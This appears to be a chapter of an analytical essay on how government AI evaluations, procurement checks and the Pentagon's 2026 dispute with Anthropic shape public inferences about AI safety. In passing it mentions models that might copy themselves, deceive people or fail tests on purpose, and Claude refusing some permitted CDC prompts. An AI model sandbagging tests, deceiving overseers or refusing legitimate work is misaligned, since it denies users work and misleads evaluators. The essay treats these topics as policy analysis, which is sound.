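The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which called itself the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, looks mainly for abilities that could do harm on a large scale. In a statement of its approach, the AI Safety Institute (2024) listed four subjects:

- Misuse: whether a model makes it easier to mount a cyberattack or to cause harm with chemistry or biology.
- Societal impacts: how using the model affects people, and what they use it for.
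- Autonomous systems: whether a model acting with little supervision could copy itself online, deceive people or create a more capable model.
- Safeguards: how well the model's protections hold up against people trying to get round them.

Government safety tests mostly measure what a model could do if people misused it or lost control of it, whereas a customer usually wants to know how reliably it does ordinary work. A model that often made mistakes in a company's accounts might show no problems on any of these tests.

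The institute uses several methods. In automated tests, a model answers hundreds of questions. In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from it. In uplift studies, volunteers attempt a task with or without the model, so testers can see how much difference it makes. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and has to complete a long task, such as finding a hidden file on a computer system.

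Testers have little time before a model is released. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out three tiers of testing. The automated tier takes one or two weeks, including the report. If it finds something worrying, testers test manually for another week or two. A large jump in ability, or a worrying result from the manual tests, leads to the most thorough tier, which can take several weeks. By comparison, the Dutch vehicle authority assessed Tesla's supervised driving system for more than 18 months.

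In 2024, AISI said that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model and that it chose which ones to test by their estimated risk, using signs such as the computing power used to train them. It tested 16 models in its first year.

The American centre, CAISI, concentrates on national security. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its agreements with developers cover testing before and after release, and allow some testing in classified settings.

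Developers often send versions of their models to CAISI with the safeguards reduced or removed. This is a sensible way to find out what an attacker could do after defeating them. But the tested version may be quite different from the one the public will use, so the results, whether reassuring or alarming, don't apply directly to the finished product.

### Why passing is the wrong word

Writing as AISI's director and chief technology officer in *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung said that the institute's tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model. The British government had said from the start, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), that the institute "is not a regulator", would not aim to designate any system as "safe", and would hold no responsibility for release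 decisions.

AISI went further in its 2024 statement. It called its evaluations preliminary and "not comprehensive assessments", described its role as "a secondary check", and declined to guarantee that its feedback was accurate. In *Early lessons*, it explained that the science was too young for testers to certify a model, so the disclaimers are more than legal caution.

Yet the British government also hoped that testing would make people more comfortable with AI. It wrote in 2023 that the institute's work would "pave the way for increased adoption" of advanced AI, and AISI later listed public confidence among the benefits of independent testing. The two positions are compatible, because a person can take some comfort from knowing that independent scientists are looking for dangers without concluding that those scientists have found a particular model safe. But someone who has read only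 a headline may well miss that distinction.

By the Bayesian reasoning set out earlier, a model's release is no evidence that it is safe if the developer would have released it whatever the testers found. In practice, a release may be slight evidence of safety, because a developer can delay it or strengthen the model's safeguards after a bad result. AISI regards such improvements as one of the main purposes of testing. The strength of this evidence depends on how often developers act on bad results, which outsiders can rarely see.

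Under an approval regime, a regulator can reject a model. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a regime for the largest AI projects, modelled on how American agencies approve drugs and aircraft. A developer would need a regulator's permission before a large training run and again before deployment, and would have to support its application with evidence of safety. Release would then mean that a regulator had examined and accepted this evidence.

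As reported, the main proposals in Congress would let the government object to a model, but would not make every model wait for permission. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a Senate plan for a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models, and that the draft would override state AI laws.

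The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. A requirement to evaluate a model isn't in itself a requirement to get permission to deploy it. The fact that a model is on sale would justify different conclusions under the two requirements.

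| Arrangement | If the results are bad | What release tells the public |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary test | The developer decides what to do | Very little about safety |
| Compulsory test with no veto | The developer decides, though it can't avoid the test | Only that somebody tested the model |
| Government power to block | Officials may stop the release | Officials did not object, if they looked |
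| Approval regime | The model stays off the market | A regulator accepted the evidence of safety |

The government is not about to gain the power to block AI models. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) had earlier reported that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, and *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) described how a single objection held up another bill. People who follow such news casually could easily think that the government already has this power.

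### The American framework of 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs federal agencies to build a classified set of benchmarks that measure how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model scores highly enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

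The order also directs agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask whether a model under development meets the definition, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in this section of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

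Both of the order's labels are easy to misread. A model is designated a "covered frontier model" for being very capable at hacking, so the label signals danger, though it sounds like a mark of quality. If a developer truthfully announced that the NSA had designated its model, some customers would probably be reassured. "Trusted" describes the organisations that receive a model early, not the model itself.

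At the beginning of August, US officials finished a framework for voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished.

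The benchmarks are kept secret for security, because publishing them could help people train a model to evade them. But as a result, someone who hears that a model has been through the federal process can only guess what that involved, and could as easily imagine a full safety inspection as a test of hacking ability. By contrast, anyone can read *Smith v. Maryland* to find out what principle the Justices relied on.

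In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards while the agencies keep the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Outside assessment would give people a better reason to rely on the NSA's judgement about hacking, but that judgement would still cover only hacking.

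Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the framework would also exclude open models, a large class of models that anyone can download and modify. A business that builds a product on one of these can't cite a federal test, but its customers may not know that open models are exempt.

Although the tests are voluntary, the government has restricted models by other means. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials had to approve each partner. In the article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University,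 calls the result "soft compliance" and says companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

This makes the wide release of a powerful American model more informative than the text of the order implies, because it suggests that officials who were willing to intervene saw no urgent reason to. But their concern was hacking and national security, so the release is not evidence that a model gives sound medical advice or can safely handle a customer's money. If officials never examined the model, we can infer nothing from its release.

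Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reported that in September the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked the two companies not to share new models with Britain's AISI until American authorities had tested them. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. An unnamed US official said that the policy applied to every new frontier model. By 11 October the administration had reversed it, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

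Anyone who assumed that AISI tests every leading model before release was therefore probably wrong about the newest ones. Developers released those models anyway, because AISI testing had never been a condition of release.

### How reporters, developers and buyers describe the tests

News reports often make the tests sound more like an approval process than they are. The headline by Dahlkamp and colleagues calls the framework a "vetting plan", although the summary beneath it describes a voluntary review. When CAISI signed its agreements in May, Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* announced a review "ahead of public release". That is accurate, but a reader could reasonably expect such a review to decide whether a model is released.

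CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* contains a smaller error about timing. It describes companies sharing previews with the government before the models reach the public. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which may be well before public release. The developer could keep changing the model in the meantime, so the public version may differ from the one officials saw.

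Other reports are worded carefully. Stanciuc's headline includes both "voluntary" and "hacking", the two facts a reader most needs. These are only a few examples. They show what readers could infer, not what they did infer, and nobody has counted how often the press uses each kind of wording.

A newer arrangement may cause more confusion. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord containing voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The White House is announcing the audits, but the companies will choose and presumably pay the auditors. People who want auditors with no financial ties to the firms, like those Scharowski and colleagues interviewed, might trust the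 audits less if they knew this.

Developers have a commercial reason to mention government tests, and can do so without saying anything false. When Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) had completed pre-release safety testing of the model. It presented this as part of its commitment to safety, and did not say what the testers had found. The announcement was consistent with AISI's disclaimers, but readers tend to assume that a company would not mention a test its model had done badly in, so they may infer that the result was good.

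OpenAI gave more detail in September 2025, when it reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a web browser on a customer's behalf. OpenAI said it had fixed both within one business day. Customers can judge the product better from a report like this than from knowing only that it was tested. They learn that it had serious flaws and that these two were fixed, though not how many remain.

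The tests' influence on corporate buyers is harder to trace because companies seldom publish their reasons for choosing a supplier. A manager who has to justify a purchase to a board or an insurer could cite a government test, but this would be a weak justification, since AISI won't guarantee the accuracy of its feedback. Buyers have an advantage over the public because they can ask the developer for the results and refuse to buy if it won't share them.

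### Models, products and autonomy

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies data and AI, has criticised this kind of testing, arguing that people can learn little about a product from tests of the model it is built on. One model might power a homework helper, a legal search tool and an agent that pays a company's bills. Each product gives the model different instructions, data and permissions, and the worst mistake the model can make also varies.

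AISI accepts much of this. In *Early lessons*, it wrote that a more sophisticated approach would be to retest a model after significant changes, such as linking it to new tools or training it further for a particular field. Such changes turn a supervised assistant into an autonomous one. Suppose AISI tests a model, and a company then uses it to draft payments that an employee approves. If the company later lets the model send the payments itself, the test becomes less relevant even though the model hasn't changed. Someone who thinks of the test result as a property of the model will miss this.

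The criticism applies less to tests of finished products, such as CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent. Testers can also reply that they never set out to certify products, and that testing an underlying model can give early warning about every product built on it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) issued a warning in December 2026. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, where models had to find and exploit a route on their own. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences.

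AISI had no power to block the model, but its findings gave the public useful information. The testers had switched off the safeguards, and AISI cautioned that the results don't reflect how the models behave in public use. Readers are therefore likely to overestimate the danger, and some will conclude that the version they can buy would break into any network on request. Constantin's summary mentions that the safeguards were off, which suggests that news coverage can keep a caveat if it is short enough.

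Tests of this kind are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. A single success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to ask. If a model succeeded at an attack in one attempt out of ten (an invented figure), testers who tried once would miss the ability 90% of the time, and testers who tried ten times would still miss it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that its red-teamers usually tried each scenario only once. It also admitted that it was a long way from drawing out everything that a determined attacker could, and noted a concern that future models might be manipulated into failing tests on purpose.

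An alarming result therefore deserves more weight than a reassuring one from the same testers. If a tested model goes on sale and nobody reports a problem, that silence deserves very little weight, because the testers may have found nothing or may have found something they could not discuss. AISI can't publish all its results because some are sensitive, and the American benchmarks are classified.

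Even a safety warning could make people more willing to accept AI autonomy. A model that breaks into a guarded network by itself can plan and finish a long task, which might encourage a company that is considering letting an AI agent run its computer systems overnight. But the test shows only that the model can work alone, not that it will keep to its task or stop when it should. When AISI tests for autonomy, it looks for behaviour that could escape human oversight, so a high score is a reason for more supervision.

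No published study seems to have measured what the public infers from a government test of an AI model, so the nearest evidence comes from other fields. Schwartz and Woloshin's survey on drug approval suggests that people can badly overestimate what an official examination covers. In Bracic and colleagues' experiment, patients valued the Mayo Clinic's certification as highly as the FDA's approval, so AISI's lack of a veto may do little to weaken the impression its tests make. But the Mayo Clinic and the FDA had approved the product in that experiment, while AISI does not approve the models it tests.

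An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give everyone the same description of an AI assistant that drafts payments for its owner to approve. One group would read nothing about testing. A second would read that a government institute had tested the underlying model before release, and a third would also read that the institute had no power to stop the release. Everyone would then say whether they thought the government had found the assistant safe, and whether they would let it make payments without asking. If the second group was more willing than the first to allow this, reading about the test would have made people more accepting of autonomy that no official had approved. The third group's answers would show whether one sentence about the institute's lack of power is enough to prevent that effect.

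## Government use of AI as a sign of approval

A government agency's decision to start using an AI system is a weaker and vaguer sign of approval than a regulator's sign-off. A regulator answers a stated question, whereas a purchase shows only that officials found the system worth its price, often for work outsiders know little about. People who hear of the purchase may assume that somebody vetted the system first, which is partly right, but the vetting covers less than they might think.

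### What agencies check before using an AI service

Before a US agency puts its data into a cloud service, the service normally needs a security authorisation from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), part of the General Services Administration (GSA). According to a draft of FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024), the review considers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the data, meaning that outsiders should not be able to read the data, tamper with it or cut the agency off from it. The review does not certify the quality of what the service does, so a chatbot that kept its data secure but got half its answers wrong could pass.

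The agency has to judge the rest. One of its officials reviews the security file, accepts the risk and issues an authority to operate. Some agencies also test the AI itself. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new version of Anthropic's Claude with prompts that imitate real tasks, as Judge Rita Lin records in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

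| Check | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP authorisation | Security of the agency's data | Whether the AI does its job well |
| Authority to operate | Whether this agency accepts the risk | Whether another agency or a business should |
| Pentagon evaluation of a Claude model | Security, and behaviour on test prompts | Behaviour in work unlike the prompts |
| Clearance to handle secrets | Whether the company can support classified projects | How its AI behaves |

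In August 2025, FedRAMP began moving chatbots for federal workers to the front of its queue. Its criteria (FedRAMP, 2025) included single sign-on, separation of each customer's data, and either demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. None concerned the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list. FedRAMP had planned to use benchmarks for a similar fast track in 2024, but GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) announced a switch to model cards, in which developers describe their own models.

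Demand from agencies helped a service get reviewed sooner, but the service still had to pass. For Microsoft's GCC High, a cloud service for government, existing use also helped secure the authorisation itself. ProPublica reports that Microsoft gave FedRAMP only partial information and that the review took nearly five years. Agencies could use the product in the meantime, and it spread through the government and the defence industry. By late 2024, the reviewers felt they had little choice but to authorise it, largely because so many agencies already relied on it. *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the authorisation came with a kind of "buyer beware" notice but still helped Microsoft expand a government business worth billions.

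GCC High's authorisation partly reflected the decisions of earlier users who had adopted the service without waiting for the reviewers' doubts to be resolved. The reviewers' opinion of it had not improved, but other agencies could easily take the authorisation as proof that those doubts had been settled. GCC High is not an AI product, but the same thing could happen with one. Draft rules from FedRAMP (2026) would help agencies reuse certifications consistently across government. Reuse saves work, but it also means that 20 agencies using a service may be relying on a single security review.

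FedRAMP's trademark rules forbid companies from using its name or logo in a way that implies government endorsement. Yet FedRAMP's *Brand Guidance for Cloud Service Providers* lets a company with the right status call its product "FedRAMP Certified". A customer who doesn't know what FedRAMP examines could well read those words as an endorsement.

### Government use and public trust

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of attitudes to AI and concludes that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in the AI systems themselves. It also finds that people see AI differently in fields they associate with care, such as health, than in fields they associate with control, such as policing and defence. If this is right, a public hospital's use of a model might reassure people more than the army's use of it would.

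This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because nearly 60% of the studies were surveys and only 12.4% were survey experiments. A survey may find that people who trust the government also trust AI, but these people may be more trusting in general. If so, news that an agency had adopted a chatbot would not change their minds about AI.

### Claude at the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic resembles a slippery slope. The Pentagon was already using Claude under two limits (A) and wanted a contract without them (B).

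American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and it gained more official recognition over time. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, Claude received FedRAMP's High authorisation, the strictest level for unclassified data. In July, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. In August, GSA agreed to make Claude Gov, a version for national security users, available to all three branches of government.

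Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. These limits were contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

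Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, but he based his demand on authority. He told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department, and he publicly accused the company of trying to seize one over military operations. On an attitude-altering slope, officials would instead have reasoned that Claude's good record in permitted work showed it was ready for the rest. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Officials could therefore demand the right to decide without believing that Claude was fit to run an autonomous weapon.

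Anthropic argued that success at one task did not make Claude fit for another. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the company's limits reflected how the models behave and fail, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also objected that a promise to stay within the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In a public statement, Anthropic described itself as the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks. It cited this military record to show that it was a willing supplier, while still refusing the two uses.

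Lin argued from A's history that its limits should be kept. The Pentagon had cleared and praised Anthropic for two years while the limits were in force, which she took as evidence that officials had not seen them as a security risk. A precedent can therefore protect a limit if people remember that the limit was part of it.

Existing use also strengthened the case for wider use by making the Pentagon dependent on Claude. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. The more operations rely on a model, the more harm a refusal could do, so a customer may want the limits removed even if its opinion of the model has not improved. This is one way A can lead to B without a change of belief.

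It is less clear whether Anthropic's limits could have disrupted an operation. The government did not dispute that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. But a model can refuse a request because of its training. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests the agency was unhappy with the outcome.

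### The courts disagree

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. On 27 August 2026, Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing continued use of Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down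 unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority was reviewing whether Hegseth had acted within his powers, so its decision is weak evidence about how safe Claude is for anyone else.

Because the rulings concern different laws, the second did not cancel the first. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

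Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic's lawyers argue the September ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If other AI companies reach the same conclusion, some may drop their own limits on military autonomy to protect their business. That would also make B more likely without persuading anyone that it is safe.

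### How customers read the "supply-chain risk" label

An official warning can mislead people about its reasons as easily as an approval can. One of the laws Hegseth used defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Someone who heard only the label might conclude that Claude contained a security flaw or that a foreign power controlled Anthropic.

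But Trump and Hegseth also gave political reasons. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth condemned its "arrogance". These remarks affect how much a customer should infer from the label. As an invented example, suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI vendor is a real security risk. If officials label 60% of risky vendors and 5% of safe ones, the label should raise her estimate to 57% (0.06 / 0.105). But if she thinks they would label half of the safe vendors that defy them in public, her estimate for such a vendor should rise only to 12% (0.06 / 0.51).

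Within about a week, at least a dozen federal agencies had begun removing Claude or restricting access to it, but they were following the president's order rather than making separate judgements against Claude. An internal State Department message gave "per POTUS" (the president) as the reason for cancelling everything.

Some officials soon showed they did not consider Anthropic too dangerous to work with. On the morning the company received the letter designating it a risk, a senior Pentagon official was still negotiating with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close". After Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her in March, news reports said NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

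The journalist Barbara Booth reported that defence contractors also began dropping Anthropic's technology. The risk of losing government work gave them a strong reason to do so, whatever they thought of Claude. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

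The reaction of other businesses is harder to interpret. Anthropic told the court that more than 100 enterprise customers had contacted it, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about the company and the repercussions of associating with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the FDA. These accounts come from Anthropic, which was trying to prove that the government had harmed it, and they combine doubts about the company with fear of the government. Amodei (2026) assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. This would reassure a customer worried about breaking the rules, but not one who thought Claude was insecure.

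Consumers seem to have reacted differently. On 28 February, the day after the announcements, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. Booth writes that the dispute helped Anthropic's brand with consumers. Some people may have downloaded the app out of sympathy or because they admired the refusal, and others may only have been curious about a company in the news. Downloading an app doesn't mean someone thinks it is safe, but nothing in the chart suggests that the government's condemnation put people off.

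The evidence fits obedience and fear of losing business better than a loss of trust in Claude. It doesn't rule out a loss of trust, because none of these reports compares what customers thought of Claude's safety before and after the label. People may have believed the warning if they trusted the administration and taken it as a recommendation if they distrusted the administration, as Volokh's condition of trust in the authority would predict.

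The same distrust could make the government's future approvals less persuasive. A customer who thinks officials condemned Claude for political reasons may suspect they chose a rival for political reasons too. Their use of the rival then gives her little reason to think it is safe, and even less reason to trust it with more autonomy.
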